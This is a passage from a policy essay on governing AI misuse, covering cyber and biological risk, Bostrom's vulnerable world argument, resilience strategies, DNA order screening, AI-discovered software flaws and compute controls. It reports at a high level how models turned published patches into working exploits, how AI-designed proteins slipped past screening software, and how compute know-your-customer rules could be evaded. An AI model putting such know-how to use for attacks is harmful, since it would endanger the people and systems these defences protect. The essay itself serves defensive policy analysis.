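President Trump revoked Biden's order on his first day back in office (Lewis Brisbois). The White House's *2025 AI Action Plan*, released that July, encouraged open-weight models and claimed they have "geostrategic value" because they could become global standards (quoted in FedScoop).

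The executive order of 2 June 2026 returned to monitoring the technology, this time with a focus on cybersecurity. It told the National Security Agency and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency to develop classified tests for advanced cyber abilities (Greenberg Traurig). Developers of models that met the threshold could give the government up to 30 days of access before release. The order expressly ruled out a mandatory licence (Davis Wright Tremaine, 2026). It also directed the Attorney General to prioritise cases against criminals who use AI to break into computers or steal data (Holland & Knight, 2026). The government would therefore leave the tool available and pursue the people who misused it. Ten days later, according to CEPA, it imposed the export controls on Anthropic, and the White House described them as "a last resort".

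On 4 August the White House showed AI companies its framework for the voluntary tests. It exempted American open-weight models, as Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett reported in *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost 'open' models* (2026). The tests cover closed American models with "state-of-the-art" cyber abilities, probably including those of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, according to the Chinese news agency Xinhua's *白宫AI审查排除美国开放权重模型* (2026). An open-weight model might face review later if its abilities rose sharply.

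This exemption departs from the 2024 advice to leave open-weight models unrestricted but keep evaluating them. The government now tests models that a provider can still withdraw, and exempts open-weight models, which nobody can recall. Its approach to Chinese models has also been cautious. AsiaOne's *Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use* (2026) reports that in November officials were considering whether to make American companies disclose their use of these models, which would discourage reliance on them without a new restriction.

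### If almost anyone could cause mass destruction

The most far-reaching argument is for monitoring people. In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), the philosopher Nick Bostrom asks what would happen if a technology made mass destruction easy. He compares invention to drawing balls from an urn without being able to put them back. Most so far have been white (beneficial) or grey (mixed), but the urn may also contain a black ball, a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it.

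Bostrom's main example is a thought experiment called "easy nukes". In 1933 the physicist Leo Szilard conceived of the nuclear chain reaction. Building a bomb turned out to require several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are very hard to produce. Bostrom imagines a world in which a piece of glass, a metal object and a battery were enough. Szilard might have tried to keep the discovery secret, but other physicists would have made it too. A government could have closed every physics department, but the people it expelled would have started guessing why. It could have confiscated glass and batteries, but some would always have remained. Eventually, extortionists, nihilists or people acting out of curiosity would have destroyed many cities.

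Whether such a technology leads to disaster depends partly on how society is organised. Bostrom calls the present arrangement the "semi-anarchic default condition". States cannot reliably stop every individual or small group from committing serious crimes, the world has no reliable way to make states cooperate when vital interests are at stake, and people have a wide range of motives. Some people, whom he calls the "apocalyptic residual", would destroy civilisation even at a high cost to themselves. Bostrom hypothesises that continued technological development will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely unless the world moves far enough away from this condition. He defines devastation as the death of at least 15 percent of the world's population, or a fall of more than half in global output lasting over a decade.

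He considers four ways out:

- **Restrict technological development.** Stopping it altogether would mean ending invention everywhere, which he considers a catastrophe in itself. Governments could slow dangerous technologies and speed up protective ones, but this only buys time if defence remains much harder than attack.
- **Change people's motives.** Some technologies would need only one willing attacker, so removing most of them would not be enough. He suggests that halving the apocalyptic residual might reduce the risk by only 5 or 10 percent.
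- **Establish extremely effective preventive policing.** States would be able to detect and stop almost anyone who began preparing an act of mass destruction.
- **Establish effective global governance.** This mainly addresses dangers created by states, but it could also compel a state that refused to police its own population.

In his view, preventive policing becomes necessary when the knowledge has spread and the materials are everywhere. Restricting materials works well when they are scarce, as with enriched uranium, but is impossible when they are as common as glass. Punishment does not deter someone willing to die, so the remaining option is to catch people while they are preparing.

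Bostrom describes an extreme version of monitoring, the "High-tech Panopticon", and deliberately gives its parts Orwellian names. Everyone wears a "freedom tag" around the neck, with cameras and microphones that continuously send encrypted video and sound to a computer system, where AI classifies what the wearer is doing. If something looks suspicious, an officer at a "patriot monitoring station" reviews the feed and can question the wearer or send the police. The software blurs intimate body parts and can hide identities until an investigation needs them.

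He calculates that monitoring the whole world would take less than 1 percent of global output if the cost fell to about $140 per person per year. For eight billion people, that would be about $1.1 trillion a year. He thinks the system might even save money by reducing ordinary crime. The cameras would also record whatever people typed, including requests to a model on their own computer, which providers of hosted models can't monitor.

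Bostrom acknowledges that a government could use the same system to crush its opponents, and that people who feel watched might become timid and conventional. He suggests building the capacity in advance without fully using it, and designing it so that several independent bodies have to approve any access. He also quotes a warning that such a system would be hard to dismantle and too powerful in the wrong hands. He replies that a crisis may leave only days to act, and that a system built in calm times may be safer than one built in a panic.

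The economist Robin Hanson responded to an earlier version of the argument in *Vulnerable world hypothesis* (2018). He doubts its premise that technology is moving the world towards "easy nukes", and warns that relying too heavily on governance could do harm. Someone who accepts the danger could still prefer to control hazardous research at its source, before there is any need to watch the whole population.

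Bostrom treats the hypothesis as an open question and does not conclude that the world should build the panopticon. He suggests starting with narrower measures, such as background checks for some laboratory staff, tracking of key equipment, and stricter customer checks in the biotechnology trade. A few closely monitored companies could make DNA to order, so that nobody else would need to own a synthesis machine. These measures fit the present evidence better, because biological weapons still require skill and scarce materials.

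### How good detection has to be

Suppose attackers make N attempts and monitoring stops each one with probability d, independently of the others. Each attempt succeeds with probability 1 - d, so the expected number of successes is N(1 - d). The chance of stopping every attempt is d^N, so the chance of at least one success is 1 - d^N.

| Attempts (N) | Probability of stopping each one (d) | Expected successes | Chance of at least one success |
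|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 99% | 1 | 63% |
| 100 | 99.9% | 0.1 | 10% |
| 10 | 99% | 0.1 | 10% |
| 10 | 99.9% | 0.01 | 1% |

If monitoring has a 99 percent chance of stopping each of 100 attempts at misuse, one attempt succeeds on average, and there is a 63 percent chance that at least one does. If the attempts are frauds worth $1,000 each, monitoring reduces the expected loss from $100,000 to $1,000, and the chance that at least one fraudster succeeds hardly matters. If they are attempts to start a pandemic, a 63 percent chance is intolerable. To reduce it to 1 percent, monitoring would have to stop about 99.99 percent of attempts.

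Bostrom makes a similar comparison with two imaginary weapons, each of which takes five semi-skilled people a year to make. If the weapon is a single small nuclear bomb, most cities would probably survive. If it is a biological agent that can kill billions, he expects civilisation to be destroyed within a few years. He also thinks it plausible that more than one person in a million belongs to the apocalyptic residual, which would be more than 8,000 people in a world of eight billion. If each made one attempt and monitoring caught 99 percent of them, about 80 would succeed.

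Restriction instead reduces N, the number of attempts. If N falls from 100 to 10, the same 99 percent detection leaves about a 10 percent chance of at least one success. But supporters of monitored access point out that restriction can also lower d, the chance of stopping each attempt, by pushing people towards tools that nobody monitors. Suppose restriction halves the attempts from 100 to 50, but the remaining attackers switch to open-weight models and d falls to 90 percent. The expected number of successes then rises from one to five.

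The formula simplifies reality. Attempts are not always independent, because one new jailbreak can help many attackers at once. Someone who fails can also try again, which adds to N, unless the provider or the police stop the person as well as the request.

When several kinds of monitoring are in place, one can catch what another misses. If a model provider stops 90 percent of attempts to make a pathogen, and a DNA supplier independently stops 90 percent of the rest, only 1 percent get through. An attacker who uses a private copy of a model avoids the provider's check but not the supplier's, so 10 percent of those attempts get through. A hacker who uses a private copy faces neither check, because hacking doesn't require DNA.

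## The case for preparing society for misuse

An attacker who runs a model at home avoids monitoring by a provider, but still needs something from the outside world, such as DNA from a supplier or a company that has not repaired its software. Supporters of resilience want to put most effort into strengthening these later obstacles. They expect dangerous abilities to reach almost anyone who wants them, whatever governments and AI companies do, so they want the defences in place before that happens. Most accept some restriction and monitoring, mainly to gain time.

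### Using the time before an ability spreads

Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher and former OpenAI board member, wrote *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* (2025) in reply to the plan by Hendrycks and colleagues. She agrees with them that AI could make it much easier to hack a power grid or release a new pathogen, that enough people would try, and that society cannot reliably stop them at present. But she doubts that governments can keep the models away from those people for long, because building a model with any given capability gets cheaper every year. She is equally dissatisfied with advocates of open models who show that a ban would fail but don't address the danger that remains.

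Toner's alternative is to use the adaptation buffer fully. While only private models have a dangerous ability, governments know what attackers will soon be able to do and can prepare for it. For software, she suggests training the operators of critical infrastructure, building the best models into widely used security tools, and planning how the economy would recover from a major attack. For biology, she suggests screening DNA orders, stockpiling protective equipment, detecting outbreaks sooner, and developing vaccines and drugs that work against many viruses. She offers these as illustrations, since she is not an expert in either field.

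Toner gives two ways to lengthen the buffer. Developers can delay when an ability becomes widely available, or researchers can get better at forecasting it so that defenders start earlier. Suppose an ability appears in a private model in January and an equally capable open-weight model follows in July, giving defenders six months. If developers hold back the open-weight model until October, defenders have nine months. If testers also predicted the ability the previous October, defenders have a year.

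She therefore supports limited restriction, including the current practice of keeping the most advanced models private for a while. On forecasting, she praises companies for running trials that measure uplift. In early 2025 OpenAI reported that its models were "on the cusp" of meaningfully helping novices create known biological threats. Toner concluded that the buffer for that ability had already begun and that work on defences should start immediately.

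She admits that her strategy could fail. If AI advances so fast that several new threats arrive within a few years, alongside economic disruption and international crises, she doubts that society could cope. Even a single threat could be too much if somebody discovered a technique that suddenly made models already in circulation far better at hacking, leaving no buffer, or if the operators of critical infrastructure could not change their practices in time.

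Toner thinks part of her disagreement with supporters of restriction is a misunderstanding. When she presses them, many turn out to want a delay of a year or two so that defenders can prepare, which is close to her view. Hendrycks and colleagues want more lasting restrictions. What a government does during the delay matters, because if it restricts a model for a year without preparing, it is as exposed at the end as it was at the start.

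### Avoiding harm, defending against it and repairing it

The right preparations depend on how an attack unfolds. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) divides the route from a new model to a disaster into five stages: someone develops an ability, others gain access to it, someone uses it harmfully, the use causes initial harm, and the harm has wider effects. Safety training, restricted release and closing abusers' accounts act on the first two stages. In the paper, "adaptation" means anything that reduces the damage at later stages, assuming that the ability exists and has spread.

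They illustrate this with a criminal who uses a model to write phishing emails to a company's staff. The company can avoid some attacks by making its employees' names and addresses harder to find. It can defend against others by training staff to recognise the emails and letting very few people open sensitive files. If the criminal still gets in, the company can limit the damage, for example if it has already planted false documents among the real ones.

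The table sets out some of their suggestions for an attack on critical infrastructure and sorts Toner's biological measures in the same way.

| Type of measure | Attack on critical infrastructure | Engineered pathogen |
|---|---|---|
| Avoidance: make harmful use harder or more costly to the attacker | International agreements to find and prosecute attackers | Screening of DNA orders |
| Defence: stop the attempt from doing its initial harm | AI tools that find and repair software flaws; networks for sharing warnings | Vaccines, given in advance, that protect against many related viruses |
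| Remedy: limit what follows | Backup power for hospitals; drills for restarting the grid | Early detection of outbreaks; stockpiled protective equipment; rapid production of vaccines |

Punishment counts as avoidance because it is valuable for discouraging future attackers. Bernardi and colleagues therefore include much of what supporters of monitoring want, but they also plan for attackers whom nobody detects or deters. Only the other measures remain for dealing with those attackers.

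Bernardi and colleagues define resilience as the capacity to keep adapting. A resilient society identifies a risk, chooses a response, carries it out and checks whether it worked, then starts again. Carrying out the response is often the hardest part. Governments took decades to act against smoking after the harm was well understood, and they will have much less time to respond to AI. Bernardi and colleagues recommend that developers release their models in stages, which would give everyone else more time to adapt.

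### Why several defences are less brittle than one

Kapoor and Narayanan argue for spreading defences across society in their essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute. A restriction on models protects people only while it holds, and a society that relied mainly on it will be unprepared when it fails. A company that has fixed the security flaws in its software is safer whether an attacker uses a stolen model, an open-weight model or no model at all.

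Suppose one defense relies on a single barrier that stops 99 percent of attacks, and another relies on three independent barriers that stop 80 percent each. All three barriers together let through 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2, or 0.8 percent, of attacks, so the two defenses protect people about equally well while every barrier works. But if the single barrier fails, every attack gets through, whereas if one of the three fails, the other two still stop 96 percent.

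The calculation assumes that the barriers do not fail together, but in software they often do. Thousands of organisations may each have their own security team and still run the same program, so one flaw in it exposes them all. Protection is more distributed when the layers are of different kinds. For example, an offline backup still works after a flaw has let an intruder into every server.

Kapoor and Narayanan take their main historical example from the early internet, when self-spreading programs called worms did billions of dollars of damage and 15-year-olds could knock major shopping sites offline. Governments did not respond by restricting computers. Companies began paying people to report flaws, improved browsers and operating systems, tested software automatically and got better at distributing fixes. Some of the automatic testing tools were free to download and could find flaws on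 a scale no human could match. They helped defenders more than attackers because defenders had better access to the software.

Kapoor and Narayanan do not claim that this transition was painless, and they expect AI to put schools, hospitals, power grids and small government agencies at real risk. These organisations lack the staff to use a powerful new tool even if somebody gives it to them. Kapoor and Narayanan therefore want governments to pay for AI-assisted security testing well beyond the technology industry.

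They also explain why governments have done so little of this. Resilience needs legislation, money and cooperation between many agencies and private organisations, and they think the American government is bad at all of these. But a president can restrict an AI company with one order, and the burden falls on the company that built the risky product, which many people find morally satisfying. The need for cooperation also weakens their own case, because a defence that depends on thousands of organisations will have gaps where some of them fail to do their part.

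### Biology: checking orders for DNA

A model can give instructions for making a virus, but the person following them still has to obtain genetic material, equipment and practical skill. Many laboratories order DNA from companies that build it to a customer's specification. Screening these orders is the biological defence that Toner and Kapoor and Narayanan both recommend, and it works in roughly four steps:

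1. The customer sends the supplier the sequence as a string of letters, along with a name, an institution and a delivery address.
2. Software compares the sequence with databases of genes from dangerous pathogens and toxins. Most orders match nothing of concern and go straight into production.
3. If the software finds a match, a specialist judges whether it matters, because harmless organisms share many genes with dangerous ones. The supplier also checks that the customer is who they claim to be and has a legitimate use for the DNA.
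4. The supplier fills the order, asks for more information or refuses. If the order looks like an attempt to do harm, it reports the customer to the authorities.

Much of this applies know-your-customer practice to materials. A vaccine researcher and a terrorist might order the same gene, and only a check on the customer can tell them apart. The burden on other people is small, since the great majority of orders never go to a specialist for review.

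Screening coverage is less complete. Many of the largest DNA suppliers belong to the International Gene Synthesis Consortium, an industry group whose members have agreed to screen orders and customers. Suppliers outside the group may do less, and skipping the checks saves money. A company that turns away a suspicious customer also has no sure way to warn its competitors. Some laboratories make DNA in-house with benchtop synthesisers, so screening also has to cover buyers of these machines and ideally be built into the machines' software.

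AI has also made the second step harder. Comparison with known sequences works best when a dangerous sequence resembles one already in the database. AI protein-design tools can produce sequences that look unfamiliar but may do the same thing. In October 2025 a team led by Microsoft researchers reported in the journal *Science* that screening software had missed some of these designs. Before publishing, the team had privately warned suppliers and helped write an update that caught most of the designs but not all. The team did not make the proteins, so nobody knows how many would have functioned. Like other software with security flaws, screening software will need more such updates as the design tools improve.

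The American rules work through research funding. In April 2024 the Biden administration published a framework under which institutions with federal research money would have to buy synthetic DNA from suppliers that screen orders. In May 2025 President Trump ordered his science office to revise or replace the framework within 90 days, and the deadline passed without a replacement. The AI Action Plan of July 2025 again called for federally funded institutions to use suppliers that screen, and for suppliers to share information about suspicious customers. Such rules do not cover private buyers without federal funding, a group that would normally include a lone attacker.

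Britain issued screening guidance in October 2024 for suppliers, their customers and the makers of benchtop machines, but it was voluntary, and the American framework did not oblige every supplier to screen either. The European Commission went further in December 2025, proposing legal duties for sellers of sensitive biotechnology products as part of a Biotech Act. Such a proposal needs the agreement of the European Parliament and the member states to become law, and companies then need time to comply.

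Screening offers little protection against someone who already works with a dangerous pathogen or obtains a natural sample. But unlike a restriction on models, it remains useful after a capable open-weight model appears. Kapoor and Narayanan recommend having trusted experts try to get past screening, so that suppliers learn about the gaps before an attacker does.

### Software: finding flaws before attackers do

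The best evidence so far that an adaptation buffer can be useful comes from software. In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview but gave it only to selected defenders, through Project Glasswing. According to *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026), the defenders found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software before attackers had a comparable model. Their head start lasted about four months, until the Chinese company Z.ai released GLM-5.3 in August, an open-weight model that can also build complete attacks by itself.

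After someone finds a flaw in software, its maintainers have to write a repair, called a patch, and everyone who runs the software has to install it. An organisation with no one to install the patch gains nothing from the discovery, however early it comes.

The American government has tried to organise this work. President Trump's executive order of 2 June 2026, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), gave the Treasury 30 days to form a clearinghouse with AI companies and operators of critical infrastructure. The clearinghouse was to coordinate searches for flaws to avoid duplicated work, confirm that the flaws were real, decide which were most urgent and help distribute the patches. The order also directed the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities, which are least able to keep up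 by themselves, obtain security tools, including advanced AI models where appropriate.

The White House (2026) launched the clearinghouse in July under the name Gold Eagle and said it had already begun receiving reports of flaws. Participation is voluntary. According to SC Media's *White House launches AI-backed Gold Eagle initiative for cybersecurity vulnerability coordination* (2026), Gold Eagle coordinates repairs but does not order companies to make them. At the launch, the administration had not specified which agency would run it from day to day or how it would protect sensitive information. That protection matters because a list of serious, unrepaired flaws would be very valuable to an attacker.

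*AI-powered vulnerability clearinghouse faces deep skepticism, major challenges* (Geller, 2026) reports that experts considered the government's promises overblown but thought Gold Eagle could help organisations decide what to repair first. That would be useful to a small hospital's IT department, for example, which needs to know which ten flaws to deal with this week when AI finds thousands.

### Black October

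So many serious security flaws became public in October 2026 that people began calling the month "Black October". In *Is this the new cyber normal?*, the developer Drew Silcock (2026) listed eight problems from about a week, including a set of Linux flaws that somebody had posted in the wrong group chat.

The best known, PHP2Shell, was a pair of flaws in PHP, a programming language that runs a large share of the world's websites. They let an attacker run commands on a server and had a severity score of 9.2 out of 10, according to The Hacker News' *PHP2Shell* (2026). The security company Wiz found the flaws with the help of AI, but news of them leaked before the repairs were ready, which forced the maintainers into an emergency release. *PHP2Shell was exploited before the patch shipped* (Dowling, 2026) reports that patched versions came out on 21 October and that 32 British government services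 went offline, mostly as a precaution while staff installed the patches.

GitLab, a platform on which programmers store and manage their code, had an even more severe flaw, with the maximum severity score of 10. The Hacker News' *Critical GitLab Flaw (CVSS 10.0) Could Allow Unauthenticated RCE* (2026) reports that it let someone without an account run commands on a GitLab server, and that it affected versions going back to 7.0, released in 2014. GitLab repaired the service it hosts for customers, but organisations that ran their own copies had to install the patch themselves.

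These events partly support the resilience argument. Some of the flaws had existed for years, and restricting AI models would not have removed them. Defenders found PHP2Shell, the maintainers repaired it, and much of the visible disruption in Britain came from people taking precautions. But Dowling's report of attacks before the patch shows that defenders do not always get the time they planned for, and a careful repair process can fail when one person leaks the news.

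### How quickly a repair has to arrive

A software patch protects the people who install it, but it also helps attackers target those who haven't. A skilled person can study what the patch changes to find the original flaw. This used to take enough time and expertise that most users had a chance to update first. AI has shortened that period, and defenders who are used to taking weeks to install an update no longer have that long.

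Axios' *Anthropic's Mythos can exploit new flaws in hours* (June 2026) reported on tests in which researchers gave Mythos recently published patches. The model produced its first working demonstration of an attack on Windows in 31 minutes, and the slowest of its eight distinct Windows attacks took about 5.7 hours. It also built working attacks from eight of 18 Firefox patches.

Mythos was a restricted model, but by October the open-weight model GLM-5.3 could do similar work. In *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*, Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026) tested GLM-5.3 with colleagues at the research organisation Epoch AI. The model turned security fixes into working attacks on six recent Firefox releases, using about $1,000 of compute each time. Mozilla, which makes Firefox, had published the fixes but not yet delivered them to users, so even someone who installed every update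 on the day it arrived would have been exposed. A user could have had files and saved passwords stolen just by visiting a malicious website.

Real attackers are fast too. *GitLab Vulnerability Exploited One Day After Disclosure* (Arghire, 2026) reports that attackers began exploiting an earlier GitLab flaw in September 2026, one day after it became public. Many organisations cannot patch that quickly because they first test an update to make sure it will not crash anything, and installing it may mean shutting down a service that people are using.

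Mozilla and other makers of widely used software can narrow the gap by delivering a fix as soon as they publish it. Organisations that run the software can automate updates and separate their systems so that an intruder who enters one cannot reach the others. A bank, for example, could update its public website immediately but test changes to its payment system for longer, with extra monitoring in the meantime.

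Sending out security updates quickly can also cause harm. On 19 July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike sent customers around the world a faulty update that crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers. Airlines cancelled thousands of flights, and hospitals and banks lost the use of some of their systems. CrowdStrike said the outage was not a cyberattack. It withdrew the update in less than an hour and a half, but staff had to repair many of the computers by hand.

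CrowdStrike had designed the update to detect new methods of attack, not to repair a flaw, but a faulty patch can do the same kind of damage. Organisations therefore have to weigh the risk of being attacked before they install a patch against the risk that the patch breaks something. AI has increased the risk of attack, so they will have to accept more risk from faulty patches or get better at testing and reversing updates.

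### Defences that take months and defences that take years

An adaptation buffer is long enough only if defenders can finish their work before it ends, which is possible for some defences but not others.

| Defence | Time needed | What slows it down |
|---|---|---|
| Finding flaws in major software with a restricted model | Months; Project Glasswing found more than 10,000 | Access to the model and people to confirm the results |
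| Setting up a clearinghouse | About six weeks from the executive order to the launch of Gold Eagle | Getting participants to act on its advice |
| Writing and installing an urgent patch | Days for a well-run service, much longer elsewhere | Testing, downtime and shortage of staff |
| Replacing old software at waterworks and power companies | Years | Cost, and machinery that operators cannot easily stop |
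| Making DNA screening a legal duty | Years | Legislation, and differences between countries |
| Developing a vaccine against a new virus | About 11 months for the first Covid-19 vaccines, after years of related research | Clinical trials and manufacturing |
| Developing vaccines or drugs that work against many viruses | Years or decades | Unsolved scientific problems |

Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* puts the lag of open-weight models in cyber capabilities at six to seven months. That is enough time to repair a browser or search an important program for flaws, but not to rebuild a waterworks or develop a new class of drugs. Governments would have to begin those projects long before a dangerous ability appears. Forecasts help only if somebody acts on them. By December 2026, OpenAI's warning about biological threats was more than a year and a half old, and the American framework for DNA screening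 had missed its August 2025 deadline for revision.

Because these defences are so slow, supporters of restriction need controls on biological abilities to last for years. Supporters of resilience can answer that several biological measures are quicker than a new vaccine. A government can buy masks within months, and a supplier can start screening without waiting for a law. These measures would reduce the danger but not remove it.

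Money spent on defences that are slow to build is also less likely to be wasted if the forecasts are wrong. A better system for detecting outbreaks would help against natural epidemics even if no terrorist ever used AI to make a virus. By contrast, restricting a model that turns out to be harmless only deprives people of its benefits.

### What Black October changed for a defender of open models

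Nathan Lambert, who writes the AI newsletter *Interconnects*, has long argued that people exaggerate the dangers of open-weight models. In his April 2026 post *Claude Mythos and misguided open-weight fearmongering*, he admitted that an open-weight model as capable as Mythos would be a more complicated case than earlier scares, because the danger to computer systems was real and present. He also thought the best closed models were still well ahead at working reliably as agents.

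By early October, before the disclosures, he was more confident. GLM-5.3 had been public for over a month, and he saw little evidence that much had changed. He wrote that if Anthropic had accidentally released Mythos as an open-weight model in April, the world would have been "more or less fine". He expected more security incidents, but saw them as an acceleration of an existing problem.

Lambert (2026) wrote in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* on 30 October that he still largely stood by this view but was nervous about it. He withdrew some of the reassurance in the word "fine". He now expects that the whole industry will be forced to change how it maintains software, which will be expensive and hard work. He also gives more credit to the people in AI safety who predicted a period of instability without calling it a catastrophe.

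He kept the rest of his argument. Finding a flaw is only one step in an attack, and someone exploiting a flaw in Firefox still has to get victims to visit the right website. The disruption had so far fallen mainly on organisations that run large digital services, and public infrastructure had not collapsed. He took reports of overstretched emergency security teams as a sign that people were responding. He still believes that open models help balance attack and defence, since defenders can use them too.

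Lambert's claim about April is harder to support than his claim about October. By the time GLM-5.3 arrived, defenders had spent about four months using Mythos to search for flaws and had found thousands. The open-weight Mythos that Lambert imagines in April would have given attackers the same ability on the same day as defenders, before any of that work was done. The defenders' head start may partly explain why the damage in the weeks after GLM-5.3 was fairly limited.

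## Whether computing power can serve as a chokepoint, as uranium does

A head start for defenders would last longer if attackers could not get enough compute to build or run their own model. Hendrycks and colleagues want governments to treat advanced AI chips like enriched uranium, partly because inspectors can count chips. But compute controls can only stop people who need a lot of compute.

### Why governments can control uranium and plutonium

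A nuclear bomb needs fissile material, a scarce form of uranium or plutonium that can sustain an explosive chain reaction. Less than 1 percent of natural uranium is uranium-235, the form a bomb needs, and concentrating it takes a plant full of centrifuges. Plutonium comes from spent reactor fuel, and extracting it also takes an industrial plant. Fissile material cannot be copied, so a country that gives away a kilogram no longer has it.

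Uranium is also hard to produce or move in secret. In *AI and the A-bomb*, an essay for the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, Klyman and Piliero (2024) point out that outsiders notice when reactors, fuel, centrifuges and scientists cross borders. Few states have nuclear programmes, and intelligence agencies watch them closely.

Finally, a bomb needs a known minimum amount of nuclear material. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear facilities, assumes that somebody might be able to make one from 8 kilograms of plutonium, or from highly enriched uranium containing 25 kilograms of uranium-235. Inspectors can therefore weigh a country's stock and know how serious a shortfall is.

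Controls on fissile material also allow most peaceful uses. Power stations can run on fuel that is not enriched to bomb grade, and the United States has agreements with nearly 50 countries under which they receive nuclear fuel and promise not to enrich their own. Klyman and Piliero see no such dividing line in AI, because the same model could help a chemist develop a drug and a terrorist make a nerve agent.

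### How advanced chips compare

Chips most resemble uranium in how few companies can make them. One Taiwanese company, TSMC, manufactures most of the advanced ones, using machines from one Dutch company, ASML, and Nvidia dominates their design. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026), a review of 20 ways to monitor or control AI hardware, reports that fewer than two dozen factories in the world could make the more advanced chips in 2023.

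Training a frontier model takes tens of thousands of these chips, in one data centre or a few linked ones, running for weeks or months. The chips use a lot of electricity and give off heat that an infrared camera can detect from a distance. Even BLOOM, a 2022 language model that was small by today's standards, used about 3,600 kilowatt-hours a day in training, roughly as much as 120 American homes. But an electricity meter alone cannot distinguish training from other heavy computing, such as climate simulation, and Ansari found no published study of how often it would give a false alarm.

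Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn reject the comparison with uranium in *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* (AI Frontiers, 2025). They describe the nuclear regime as essentially an export cartel, which works only if its members control something that nobody else can do without. They think chips don't meet this condition because smugglers have taken large numbers of Nvidia's best chips to China, Chinese companies may learn to make their own, and better algorithms can partly make up for weaker hardware. Export controls also give buyers a reason to find substitutes. The controls do gain a government some time, and Horowitz and Kahn think what matters is how it uses that time.

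Klyman and Piliero are more hopeful about chips. They note that the United States and China control more than two-thirds of the world's compute, and they think restrictions can limit who builds the most advanced models. Once a model exists, however, they consider its spread next to impossible to prevent, because it is software. An assessment that Ansari cites calls American export controls "mostly successful" at slowing the spread of the best chips, but also documents smuggling through third countries. Whether chip controls work matters less for small actors, because they can use a model that somebody else has trained.

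| Property | Fissile material | Chips for training a frontier model | Chips for running a finished model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scarce | Yes | Yes, while a few companies dominate production | No; a good home computer can run smaller models, and anyone can rent a larger machine |
| Physical | Yes | Yes, but they produce a file that anyone can copy | Yes, but a user needs only a few |
| Detectable | Yes | Usually, because the data centre is large and uses a lot of power | No; the machine looks like any other computer |
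| Known minimum amount | Yes, several kilograms | Only an estimate, which falls as methods improve | Very little |

### Know-your-customer rules for compute

Most AI developers rent chips from cloud companies. *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (Egan and Heim, 2023) proposes that the US government require these companies to check their largest customers, as banks already do. The checks would apply to anyone using about as much compute as it took to train the leading models of the time, such as GPT-4. Training GPT-4 cost an estimated $50 million, so the scheme would have covered only a handful of models.

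It would have worked roughly like this:

1. The cloud company adds up the hours each customer uses its chips, which it already does for billing, and converts them into operations.
2. It gets a warning when a customer reaches 50 percent of the threshold, and another at 80 percent.
3. Before the customer crosses the threshold, the company collects its name, proof of incorporation and list of directors. It also identifies the people who ultimately own or control the customer, with their dates of birth, nationalities, home addresses and government identity numbers. It checks these details against official registers and asks what the compute is for.
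4. If the customer fits a high-risk profile set by the government, for instance because nobody can tell where its money comes from, the company reports it. A customer who reaches the threshold without passing the checks loses access.

Egan and Heim see controlling access to cloud computing as more precise than controlling the sale of chips. A government cannot recall an exported chip, but a cloud company can cut off a customer at any time.

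Banking also shows how customers might get around the rules. When American banks had to report cash transactions above $10,000, people began splitting their money into smaller deposits. An AI developer could divide a project among several cloud companies or hide behind shell companies. Cloud companies could detect some of this by sharing information, but antitrust law may limit what competitors can tell each other. The government would also have to enforce the rules. American banks largely ignored their reporting duties from 1972 until 1985, when a $500,000 penalty against the Bank of Boston led to a sharp rise in reports.

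The scheme was not meant to catch small actors. Egan and Heim acknowledge that some less advanced models, which need little compute, already raise concerns about chemical and biological weapons, but they argue that monitoring the compute of every AI model would burden the industry and collect too much information to be useful. They also leave aside inference, which means running a finished model to get answers from it. They do suggest two tiers, with a light identity check for all cloud customers and the full investigation only for the largest. The light check might reach someone who rents a few chips to run an open-weight model.

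### Telling training from inference without reading the data

A customer who rents thousands of chips might be training a model, running one for millions of users, or simulating the weather. Cloud companies generally promise not to look at customers' code and data, and some sell services designed to make looking technically impossible. *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) explains how a company could still work out what kind of job is running, a process called workload classification.

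The first indication is the bill, which shows how many chips the customer has rented, of what type, and for how long. The company can then look at power use and network traffic, which many companies already record to keep their machines working. In a large training run, tens of thousands of chips are busy at a fairly constant rate, exchange data with one another in regular patterns, and have little contact with the internet. Chips that serve users receive requests from outside and send back answers, and their workload rises and falls with demand.

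The company can also estimate the size of the job by multiplying the number of chips by their maximum speed, the time in use and the share of that speed they typically achieve. For example, 1,000 chips that can each perform 10^15 operations a second, running for 30 days at 40 percent of that speed, perform about 10^24 operations. Without knowing anything else about the work, the company then knows that this customer cannot have completed a training run of 10^26 operations on its machines.

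In one experiment, researchers trained classifiers on technical records from more than 3,000 jobs on AI chips. The classifiers were 95 percent accurate at telling AI jobs apart across ten types of model. Heim and colleagues doubt that the classifiers would do as well in a commercial data centre. The researchers had run most of the jobs themselves, with more uniform software and hardware than real customers use, and nobody was trying to disguise a job.

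A classifier that identifies frontier training runs with 95 percent accuracy might not be accurate enough. Suppose a cloud company runs 10,000 jobs and only 10 of them are frontier training runs. The classifier would flag nine or ten of these, along with about 500 other jobs, so about 98 percent of its warnings would be false. Heim and colleagues would avoid most of these false alarms by examining only customers who have rented enough hardware to train a frontier model. They would also ask those customers to declare what they are doing and compare the answers with the technical records.

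They give cloud companies four roles:

- **Securing:** protecting model weights and other sensitive files from thieves.
- **Keeping records:** storing information about customers and their use of compute, so that investigators can trace who was responsible after an incident.
- **Verifying:** checking who customers are, what kind of job they are running and how much compute it uses.
- **Enforcing:** limiting or ending a customer's access when it breaks the rules.

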